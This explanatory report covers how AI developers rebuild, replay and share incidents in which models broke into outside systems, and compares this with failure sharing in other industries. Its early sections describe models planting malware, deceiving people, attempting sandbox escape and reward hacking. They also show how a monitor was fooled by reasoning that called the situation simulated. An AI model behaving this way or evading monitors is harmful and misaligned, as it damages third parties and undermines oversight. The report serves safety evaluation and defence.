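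Anthropic tested a simple remedy on the internal research model by telling it that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In reruns from the point where the model found its target gone, the model gave up every time within four turns. When the reruns started later, after the model had begun to consider whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

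Training may help too. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are deliberately impossible and reward the model for accepting failure. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of tasks that teach appropriate limits. In simulated scenarios, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had not trained the released model on its early versions of these tasks, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and it now calls leaving them out a mistake. Another developer facing the same choice can learn from that mistake without seeing any of Anthropic's data.

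OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for stopping safely when a task is broken. Neither report proves that impossible tasks caused the intrusions, since many models fail at impossible tasks without attacking anyone. But any developer can list the test tasks that no model has solved, check whether its models have a working way to give up, and read the longest runs on those tasks first.

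### Rebuilding OpenAI's incident

Anthropic also turned the incidents into tests. It built a simplified simulation of OpenAI's case in which a model could complete its task only by breaking into mock versions of an internal service and then Hugging Face. The simulation included a message board with notes, apparently left by other models, explaining how to do this. Anthropic kept the break-ins easy so that the test would measure a model's willingness to attack rather than its ability.

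None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack (exploit flaws in its grading) attacked it in 38% of runs.

The variant makes the zeros much more informative, because without it they could have meant that the task was confusing or that the simulation didn't work. Its result also fits OpenAI's findings that attempts to cheat on the test were a main driver of the real incident and that similar cheating had increased during training. The ordinary Opus 4.8 scored zero, so the variant's extra training probably explains its different score.

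The zeros still don't prove that the models would never do this. The error bar on the variant's score runs from roughly 26% to 52%, which is about what 50 runs would give. If each production model also had 50 runs, a true rate of up to about 6% could have produced no attacks. A company that runs thousands of tests a week needs a much lower rate.

The simulation also left out much of what happened at OpenAI, where the models worked together over several days, used a very large amount of reasoning, and found previously unknown flaws. The best check of the simulation would be to run the original model in it, but only OpenAI could do that, and it quarantined the model after the incident.

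### Rebuilding its own incidents

Anthropic could run this check for its own case, and the rebuild passed. In a broken capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated internet, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, such as planting malicious software, deceiving someone or breaking into a third party's system. The scenario also drew on a separate incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute. A third test, based on ordinary programming work, measured how often a model tried to escape its sandbox when it couldn't finish the task any other way.

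| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag rebuild | Attempted to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in one test but did severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Mythos 5 scored 0%, the best possible result, on the simulation of OpenAI's incident, although it had already broken into a real company's systems. A developer that tests a model against only one company's incident could therefore miss a serious weakness that another company's incident would expose.

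A developer can't use these rates as forecasts. In the capture-the-flag rebuild, another AI model controlled the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably made harm more common than it would be in a fixed environment. Nobody knows how often real users create similar conditions. Small differences in the table also mean little. If each model had 150 runs, the nine-point difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 is slightly less than two standard errors. The gap between Mythos 5 and every other model is far too large to be due to chance.

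### Replaying one model's transcript on another

Replaying a transcript is quicker than a rebuild, which can take weeks. The developer gives a second model the first model's transcript up to a chosen point and records what the second model does next. Anthropic did this with nine models and three of the incidents, cutting each transcript off just before the original model did something harmful, and counted how often each model refrained from harmful action on its next turn.

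| Model | Mythos 5's transcript | Internal research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the transcript | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | About 25% | About 48% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | About 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

*Approximate share of replays in which the model did not go ahead on its next turn.*

Opus 5 was among the best models on one transcript and among the worst on another. A developer who used only the first would have concluded that Opus 5 had no problem, and one who used only the second would have concluded that it was no better than the model that carried out the attack. Three transcripts are still very few, so even Mythos 5.1, whose results were consistent, could perform differently on a fourth.

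The way replays are built also makes most models look better than the model that wrote the transcript. Each transcript exists because that model went wrong at that point, so a different model will often do better there even if it fails just as much elsewhere. Borrowed red-team prompts have the same bias. It is fairer to compare models that didn't write the transcript with each other. Mythos 5.1 did better than most of them on Mythos 5's transcript, but on the internal research model's transcript, the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back slightly more often than Mythos 5.1, about 85% of the time.

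The starting point of a replay matters as much as it does when one car's software takes over from another's in a simulation. A late start gives the second model a long history of another model's bad decisions, and the test with scope reminders suggests that a few turns of activity can outweigh an instruction. An early start is fairer, but the second model may never reach the situation that caused the trouble. It makes sense to replay from several points and report all the results.

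A model that holds back for one turn hasn't necessarily stopped. The internal research model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, so that continuing once usually meant continuing again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Longer reruns would help, but someone has to simulate the outside systems' responses, and the longer the rerun, the more of it is invented.

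### When a model recognises the simulation

In every run of the capture-the-flag rebuild where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its chain of thought had described at least part of the situation as fake. In 76% of these runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it encountered as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

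A model that attacks during a test after correctly identifying it as a simulation may be harmless on the real internet, or it may mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. It gets the same high score in both cases. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Real transcripts reduce this problem. The tool outputs in Mythos 5's transcript came from the real internet, and copies of the model shown them out of context usually recognised them as real. A written scenario can't supply that kind of evidence, so a recipient should ask for the transcript as well as the description, even if it plans to build its own simulation. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but said in July it couldn't yet release more, to protect the organisations the models had broken into.

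Publishing an incident can make later tests based on it less reliable, because future models may learn about the incident from their training data. A model trained on reports of the Hugging Face attack might refuse to repeat it and still make the same mistake with another company. Changing the names in the test won't fix this if the story stays the same. A developer that wants to keep using an incident as a test needs variants that it never publishes.

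### Testing the monitor instead of the model

A developer can also use a transcript without running a simulation. It can give the transcript to its own monitor, the system that reads a model's activity and raises alarms, and check whether the monitor raises one.

When Anthropic did this, one of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor, itself an AI model, had concluded from Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack. A separate safeguard that blocks dangerous actions one at a time would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise.

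OpenAI's experience was more encouraging: it found that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. But several of the models in OpenAI's incident had written that they were attacking a third party, possibly without authorisation, whereas Mythos 5 wrote that everything was simulated. OpenAI's monitors could therefore do well on its own incident and still miss one like Anthropic's. OpenAI had also improved the monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so its own incident is no longer a fair test of them.

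OpenAI, or anyone else who relies on written reasoning, could run a monitor on the published Mythos 5 transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without it. If the monitor raises far fewer alarms with the reasoning, it has the same weakness as Anthropic's monitor. As with safeguard classifiers, the two developers' models don't need to be alike for this test.

### Outside checks on the companies' accounts

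Most of this evidence comes from companies investigating themselves. Anthropic's September assessment was more critical of its models than the July report, which makes it more believable, but Anthropic chose the tests and used its own AI models to grade most of the results. Some of the assessment's summaries also don't match its data. For example, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 at 70% and Mythos 5 at 59%.

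METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety organisation, investigated the alignment side of OpenAI's incident and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. For the four incidents at Anthropic, an agreement gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. If the work began when Anthropic announced it in September, the initial period ended in early November. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on these incidents. Its involvement has already helped, however, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing transcripts for it.

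The terms of METR's other work on Anthropic show how much an outside review can leave out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. It used its right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

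That assessment was about the pace of research, but the same conflict could arise with incidents. The details that would help a competitor build a good test may also reveal how a company trains its models. Other developers can judge from a redacted review whether to believe a diagnosis, but they may not be able to build anything from it.

Other developers can at least use the published Mythos 5 transcript to check one of Anthropic's main findings. They can show its tool outputs, one at a time, to their own model and to a few security engineers, and count how many look real. If the share is close to 79%, the evidence was available to Mythos 5. If most of the outputs look ambiguous, Anthropic's first diagnosis was more accurate than its second.

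## Measuring whether the borrowed data helped

A developer that trains a new system on borrowed records may find that it fails less often than the old one. The records may not be the reason, because the new system has usually had more training and tuning, and it may have faced different attacks. The developer needs a controlled trial to find out what the borrowed data contributed.

### The versions to compare

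Say a lab has 5,000 red-team transcripts and another lab offers 5,000 more. The recipient trains three versions of its model:

- an own-data version, on its own 5,000 transcripts
- a borrowed-data version, on those plus the other lab's 5,000
- a new-data version, on its own 5,000 plus another 5,000 that its red-teamers have just collected

If the borrowed-data version does better than the own-data version, the extra transcripts helped. If the new-data version does much better still, the lab should probably spend its money on its own red-teamers. Without the new-data version, the lab would credit the contributor with a gain that any 5,000 extra transcripts might have produced.

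Collecting 5,000 transcripts for a trial is expensive, but a developer with plenty of data can simulate having less. Londschien and colleagues did this with intensive care data, training models on random subsets of a database's own patients, starting with 25. For five databases, the outside data helped as much as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients would have, and it added nothing once a database had 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. For a children's hospital, it helped only as much as data from about 100 local patients on two of the tasks.

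Every version needs the same number of training steps. If the lab goes through each dataset once, the versions with 10,000 transcripts train for twice as long, and the effect of the extra training can be mistaken for a benefit of the data. In Abe and colleagues' simulations, extra updates produced part of the apparent gain from grouping robots. Engineers can also make the borrowed data look more helpful than it is if they tune the borrowed-data version carefully but reuse old settings for the others.

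Two training runs on identical data also produce slightly different models. If the failure rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the gap between one run with the borrowed data and one without it has a standard deviation of 0.42 points, even when the data makes no difference. Averaging five runs of each version reduces this to 0.19 points. Adding test cases doesn't remove the variation between runs, so a lab that trains each version once may mistake it for an effect of the data.

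### Choosing the test cases

The test cases should come from the recipient's own use and date from after it stopped collecting training data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a fixed jailbreak detector eventually becomes ineffective because attacks change. If the recipient tests on older cases, its models will seem to perform better than they will in actual use. The overestimate will probably be largest for the version trained on the recipient's own data, because its training and test cases come from the same period.

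Including the contributor's cases in the test can also mislead. *Early recognition of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* reports that adding a second hospital's records made a model slightly worse on the first hospital's patients and much better on the second's. A single score for both groups of patients would hide the decline at the first hospital.

Later failures are the most relevant cases, but testing only on them introduces the same bias as replaying incident transcripts. The version trained only on the lab's own data closely resembles the system that failed on them, so almost any change in the training data will look like an improvement, and new kinds of failure won't show up at all. The lab should also test on a random sample of later use, or have red-teamers attack every version equally hard.

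Another false gain appears when the borrowed data contains the test cases, for example because both labs' red-teamers copied a jailbreak from the same forum. Deleting identical text doesn't solve this, because reworded copies remain. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched an open model's training data for examples that posed the same problem as a test question in different words. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of them. In another experiment, about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were reworded questions from one reasoning test. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points even on questions from that test with no duplicate in the training data.

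The recipient should keep all transcripts that use one attack template, or all recordings of one lane closure, on the same side of the split between training and testing. It can then check for remaining overlap. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a safeguard model, used a language model's numerical representations to find the training example closest to each test case. It also tested a model trained on filtered data and found no consistent drop in performance. The second check is more informative because a similarity score can't show whether an overlap affected the result.

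The trial also has to measure lost usefulness, since a model that refuses everything never gives harmful help. The lab should test each version on harmless requests, including some that look like attacks, or check that a driving system doesn't brake in open lanes. This part of the trial needs to be about as large as the safety part. If both versions truly refuse 2% of harmless requests, the lab needs about 2,400 requests per version to rule out a rise to 3%.

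### How many trials it takes

By convention, a trial should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The second figure is the trial's power, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) notes that researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. If the two versions face separate cases and fail at rates p₁ and p₂, each needs about

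7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, each version needs 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials.

Many published comparisons are much smaller. Wang and colleagues measured attack success on 100 prompts per model. Distinguishing a 22% success rate from a 14% one on a single model would take about 360 prompts per version, so their result is convincing mainly because it held across six models.

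A paired test needs fewer trials because both versions face the same cases. The standard method, McNemar's test, counts only the cases where one version passes and the other fails. If the borrowed-data version passes six cases that the own-data version fails, and the reverse never happens, the probability of a split this uneven by chance is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. For a paired test, the sum in square brackets in the formula becomes d − (p₁ − p₂)², where d is the share of cases on which the versions differ.

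| Failure rates to tell apart | Separate cases | Same cases, half of the better version's failures shared | Same cases, all of them shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 310 | 150 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 1,600 | 780 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 | 15,700 | 7,800 |
| 1.2% and 1% | 42,700 | 23,500 | 3,900 |

*Approximate trials per version. "Shared" means that the worse version fails on the same case.*

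The last row could compare borrowed data with newly collected data. The difference is likely to be small, and most labs will be able to show only that borrowed data isn't much worse.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing reduced the number of cases needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons of real language models. Kotawala also warns about a common shortcut, multiplying an unpaired calculator's result by one minus the correlation between the two models. With three of the five calculators and formulas compared, this shortcut gave 515 cases when the right answer was 1,028.

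These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard and found that the test was too small to reliably distinguish the models in four of the pairs. The number rose to six when the analysis allowed for similarity between questions on the same subject. Red-team prompts built from the same template are not independent either. The lab should also decide on the number of trials beforehand, because checking every day and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate far above 5%.

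### Accidents too rare to count

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.1%, just as 300 borrowed prompts without a success put the share that works below about 1%. If neither version fails during testing, the results can't show which is safer.

Detecting that the rate p of a rare failure has halved takes about 47/p trials per version when the cases are separate. If a driving system seriously injures someone once in a million trips, that means 47 million trips per version. No company can wait for that many trips before deciding whether to keep a dataset, so companies have to use a proxy, a more frequent event that they expect to rise and fall with the accident rate.

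Developers can get more information from each trial by counting near misses. They can also test only in difficult conditions, such as lane closures at night, where the failure rate might be 10% instead of 0.1%. A graded score, such as how close the car came to a cone, is also more informative than a pass or fail.

Any proxy can improve while the real risk gets worse. A car trained on borrowed data about lane closures might enter fewer closed lanes but brake unnecessarily more often, and drivers behind might hit it. A developer can check a proxy by finding out whether past software versions with worse scores had more accidents. It should also use several proxies, chosen so that no single change would improve them all without reducing the real risk.

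### When another hospital's data made a model worse

Hospital studies provide some of the best-controlled evidence that adding a data source can do harm. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise nine labels, mostly diseases, in chest X-rays from four public collections, which they treated as four hospitals. They compared training on one hospital's X-rays with training on those plus a second hospital's. They tested on patients from both hospitals, which should have favoured the larger dataset. They scored each model by its lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

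Adding the second hospital's images lowered this score in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). When the researchers kept the total number of images the same, the score fell in 51%. Some of the benefit of adding the second hospital therefore came from having more images. The new-data version in the recipient's trial is meant to detect this effect.

Compton and colleagues attribute the worse results to a shortcut. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of one hospital's images and 1.3% of another's, so a model that recognises the hospital can use it as a clue to the diagnosis. The hospital is easy to recognise, since a patch of 8 by 8 pixels was enough to tell some of the hospitals' images apart. In 37 of the 47 cases that got worse, accuracy rose for patients whom this shortcut classifies correctly and fell for the others.

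Borrowed failure data could cause an extreme version of this problem. If the contributor sends only failures and the recipient's own logs are mostly successes, a failure detector can learn to recognise the contributor's data instead of failures. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested a similar mixture by adding only abnormal breast scans from two outside collections to a Canadian screening programme's data. On the programme's own patients, AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. At a fixed alarm threshold, the model had detected 66% of suspicious images, but with the added scans it detected only 53% to 55%. The programme had fewer than 150 suspicious exams, and only a fifth of them were in the test, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.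 Even so, a recipient should ask for some of the contributor's successful runs along with the failures.

Compton and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by discarding images without the disease until both hospitals had the same share of disease. This raised the score in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had done harm, but only 33 of those beat training on one hospital. Discarding images also lowered the score in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the data had not done harm.

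An improved average can also hide harm to one group. In Shen and colleagues' study of intensive care, adding data from the three most similar hospitals improved one hospital's overall result, but accuracy for its worst-served patient group fell from 75% to 50%. At another hospital, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 58% to 83%. The groups were small, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

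Some later results are much more favourable. Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of localization*, used data from 43,926 heart operations at 23 hospitals to train models that predict kidney injury, then tested them on later operations. The model trained on pooled data had an AUC of 0.856, compared with 0.770 for models trained at single hospitals. No hospital did best with its own model, though five had too few operations to train one for the mildest injuries. About half of the improvement came from the first four hospitals.

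These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Cao and colleagues' hospitals belonged to one research network and performed the same kind of surgery, and their records may contain fewer signs of which hospital they came from than X-rays do. The study also didn't compare datasets of equal size, so much of the gain may come from having data on more operations. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, training on data from seven hospitals helped on average, but one hospital got its best results when the researchers left out the data from one of the others.

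### Putting a value on one contributor

The simplest way to measure how much each contributor's data helps is to retrain the model with one contributor left out at a time. With ten contributors, this takes 11 training runs, one with all the data and ten that each omit one contributor. Doing each run five times brings the total to 55. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) reduces the computation by retraining a stand-in model instead of the full one.

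Testing the effect of leaving out one source at a time undervalues sources that overlap. Suppose a classifier blocks 60 of 100 attacks after training on the recipient's data, 70 after adding either lab A's or lab B's transcripts, and 71 after adding both. Removing either lab's transcripts means one fewer attack is blocked, so both sets look nearly worthless, but removing both would mean 11 fewer.

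A Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average of what a source adds across every order in which the sources could join. Lab A adds 10 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its value is 5.5. Lab B's value is also 5.5, and the two add up to the whole gain of 11. This is a fair basis for dividing a payment, but an exact calculation needs a trained model for every combination of sources, which means 1,024 models for 10 contributors and over a million for 20. *KAIROS* (2025) points out that valuing individual records this way needs 2^N models for N records, so developers have to approximate.

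Influence estimates use the gradients of one trained model to estimate, without retraining, how its error on a validation set would change if a record counted slightly more in training. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* averages these estimates over up to five documents per source and treats the result only as a complement to other measures. Five transcripts are unlikely to represent a collection of 5,000, and removing a whole source is a much larger change than giving one record slightly more weight.

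Every method also depends on what the recipient measures. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a finding that contributors may be able to game the values when the measure is vague. For example, if a pool paid only for blocked attacks, a contributor could profit from data that teaches a classifier to block nearly everything. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) describes a property of Shapley values that lets a recipient calculate one value for harm and another for lost usefulness, then combine them with whatever weights it chooses.

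Testing many sources also increases the risk of a false finding. If ten sources have no effect and the recipient tests each at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to help or harm. Testing each at 0.5% keeps the overall risk near 5%, but increases the number of trials needed from 2,300 to about 3,900.

### Keep, down-weight or drop

Before the trial, the recipient should decide the smallest fall in failures that would make the data worth obtaining and the largest loss of usefulness it would accept. Afterwards, it should calculate a 95% confidence interval for the fall, which is the range of values reasonably consistent with the results.

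Suppose that in 1,600 paired cases, only the own-data version fails in 24 and only the borrowed-data version fails in 8. The failure rate is 1 percentage point lower with borrowed data, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. If the smallest worthwhile reduction is 0.25 points, the whole interval is above it and the recipient can keep using the source. If it is 0.5 points, the true reduction may be too small to be worthwhile, even though the result is statistically significant.

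| Result of the trial | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above the smallest worthwhile fall, usefulness is within its limit, and no important group of cases gets clearly worse | Keep the source at its current weight |
| Failures fall, but usefulness or one group of cases suffers too much | Reduce the source's weight or balance it with successful runs, then repeat the trial |
| The whole interval is below the smallest worthwhile fall | Drop the source from training |
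| The interval includes the smallest worthwhile fall | Run more trials if they are cheap, and otherwise leave the source out for now |

The recipient can choose a lower weight by trying a few values, such as a half and a quarter, on a validation set and then testing the best one on fresh cases. If it used the final test to choose the weight, the choice would depend partly on luck. It should also repeat the trial as its own data grows, because a source worth keeping at 5,000 transcripts may add nothing at 50,000. A source dropped from training can still supply test cases.

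## What other industries gained by sharing failures

Airlines, railroads and banks have been learning about each other's failures for decades, and several researchers have tried to measure whether this helped. Nobody randomly chose which companies would see the others' failures, so the evidence is weaker than what an AI developer can get from a controlled trial on its own models. There is also less evidence than aviation's reputation suggests.

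### Airlines, railroads, banks and rockets

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) followed 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. The study mostly measured how airlines learned from their own failures. It sorted the causes into 23 categories and scored how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. Airlines averaged about 4 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, and an airline whose causes had been one standard deviation more varied had about 1.7 fewer.

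An airline executive gave an example of how variety among failures can help. A pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane, and within a year mechanics forgot to put covers back on another plane's engines. The two accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realised that both the pilot and the mechanics had been rushing to get flights out on time. Other companies' failures would add variety too, but the study didn't test that.

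Haunschild and Sullivan measured other airlines' experience only by the total miles the industry had flown. As that total grew, airlines with mixed fleets had fewer accidents and incidents, while airlines with few aircraft types did not. They point out that the total also reflects better technology and changes in regulation, so this is weak evidence of learning from others' failures.

The railroad evidence is more direct. In *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, Dahlin and Baum (2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from the level it aimed for, it benefited less from its own experience and more from other railroads'. In *My Accident or Yours*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) studied the same industry and period and found that railroads learned more from others'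 accidents than from their own. Most of this learning came through outside agencies, which recommended changes after particular accidents and wrote rules after seeing patterns across many. Congress also deregulated the railroads in 1980, and they then spent heavily on better track, which would have reduced accidents even if no railroad had learned from accident reports.

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied the survival of US banks. Failures and near-failures in a bank's own area helped it survive more than distant ones did. Banks may have benefited by taking over a failed local rival's customers rather than by learning from its failure. But near-failures helped more than failures, even though a bank that nearly fails keeps many of its customers. Learning is therefore a plausible explanation, although a recovering local economy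 could also have helped both the troubled banks and their neighbours.

A study of orbital launches by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai is sometimes cited alongside these, but it measured only what organisations learned from their own record. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. After one year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure and 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates held for three years, they would keep 70% of what they had learned from the failure and 4% of what they had learned from the success.

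### A method that finds learning in random data

Many studies of this kind predict whether an organisation will fail from its running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tried this method on simulated data in which every attempt had a 1% chance of failure and nobody learned anything. Roughly half the time, the method still produced statistically significant evidence of learning.

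The attempts made after exactly two failures show why. They are a run of successes that ends with the third failure, because that failure raises the count to three. The only failure in this group comes when the number of earlier successes is highest, so successes appear to lead to failure. The next run of successes is then wrongly attributed to the higher failure count.

Bennett and Snyder also applied the method to US liver transplants. It appeared to show that past deaths made later ones less likely, but the effect was twice as large when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones. Using a simpler test, they found that after a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points *more* likely to die within a day, compared with a usual risk of about 1.1%. Perhaps some temporary problem at the centre contributed to both deaths.

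Bennett and Snyder list the airline, railroad and launch studies among those with similar methods, but they did not rerun them. Because the methods differ somewhat, the flaw may not affect all of the results. The airline finding about varied causes may be more reliable than findings based on a simple count of failures, but the two measures were closely correlated (0.82). The journal gave Bennett and Snyder's paper an award in 2026, and the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026) quotes the awards committee's view that the flaw had shaped the conclusions of an entire literature.

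The flaw mainly affects estimates of how much companies learn from their own failures, because each outcome is added to the total that predicts the next one. A running total of other companies' accidents doesn't have this problem, but it can only go up, so it will appear to explain anything else that improved over the same years.

Later work on airlines supports the idea that outside bodies matter. *No Firm Is an Island* (Madsen and Desai, 2018) studied large airlines worldwide from 1981 to 2011 and found that how much they learned from failures depended on how strongly and actively regulators and other industry-wide bodies monitored them. A worldwide trend can't easily explain that difference, but newer aircraft or richer airlines might, if they are more common in places with strong regulators.

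### How aviation shares its failures

In the United States, a pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who makes a mistake can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run the system since 1976 and removes identifying details before sharing a report. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

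These reports depend on someone noticing a mistake and deciding to report it, so airlines also collect data from the recorders on ordinary flights and search it for warning signs, such as planes that approach the runway too fast. Since 2007, an FAA programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing has pooled this data from many airlines without identifying them. Suppose an airline finds that 3% of its approaches to one airport are too fast. If the figure for all airlines is also 3%, the problem is probably the airport or its procedures. If it is 0.5%, the airline should look at its own training.

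Flight Safety Foundation (2022) warns that an industry that learns only from accidents and serious incidents has less to learn from as its safety record improves, and recommends learning from all operations, including ordinary flights.

Someone then has to turn the findings into changes. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA and the industry set up in the late 1990s, studies the causes of fatal accidents, agrees on remedies and tracks whether its members adopt them. One early target was accidents in which pilots flew a working plane into the ground. One remedy was a warning system that compares the plane's position with a terrain map.

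Without this last step, a company may know about a problem and do nothing. Haunschild and Sullivan give the example of an Air France Concorde that crashed in 2000. Investigators learned that British Airways, the only other airline flying Concordes, had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them.

### How much credit sharing deserves

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, the safety team's first decade. Sharing data helped the team decide what to fix, but the airlines also bought newer aircraft and the FAA tightened its rules. It is hard to divide the credit between these causes. For example, pooled accident data helped show that aircraft needed a terrain warning system, but engineers had to invent it and the FAA made it compulsory.

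Accident rates were also falling long before confidential reporting began. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce accident rates for 11 large US airlines. The median fell from 13.2 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 to 7.5 in 1971–75, then to 3.6 in 1981–86. It fell about 4% a year before the mid-1970s and 7% a year afterwards. The faster fall is consistent with confidential reporting having helped, but better aircraft and training could also have caused it.

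Access to reports of other airlines' failures was not enough on its own. During Haunschild and Sullivan's study, every US airline could read the same public accident reports, but the smallest airlines had 8.8 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures and the largest had 1.2. The airlines also differed in aircraft and routes. The researchers suggest that airlines with mixed fleets, which are usually large, may have better access to industry data, as well as departments to analyse it. A small AI developer may get little from shared reports if nobody on its staff has time to read them.

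It is reasonable to believe that sharing prevented some crashes, perhaps many. None of these studies supports a particular percentage.

### Hospitals have many reports and less to show for them

*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) compares transport with health care. Over about 25 years, the risk of dying in a car accident fell by 50% and the risk of train accidents by 70%, while the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. Part of that rise comes from new definitions and better measurement, and other researchers dispute the figures. Dahlin and colleagues still conclude that hospitals improved little or not at all.

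One reason may be that a patient's death is a poor clue to whether anyone made a mistake. Suppose a particular mistake happens in 2% of cases and raises the risk of death from 5% to 10%. Out of 10,000 patients, 200 experience the mistake and 20 of them die, while 490 others die after correct treatment. An investigator who reviews all 510 deaths will find the mistake in only 4% of them, and will miss 180 of the 200 mistakes because those patients survived.

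Blame also discourages people from reporting. Bennett and Snyder quote the researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures were truly someone's fault. They usually answered 2% to 5%, but said their organisations treated 70% to 90% as someone's fault.

Collecting more failure reports doesn't help if nobody can tell which ones matter. Goedicke and colleagues present the US system for reporting medical device failures as a model for self-driving cars. But *Judgement bias in medical device recall decisions* (Medical Xpress, 2017) describes a study that found companies were more likely to under-react to users' reports about such devices when the reports contained a lot of noise. A pool of AI failure reports could have the same problem if contributors send in every odd reply from a chatbot.

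Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. In 2002, for example, the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but returned safely, and NASA did little to investigate. The next year, the same kind of failure destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven.

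### Where the comparison with AI is weakest

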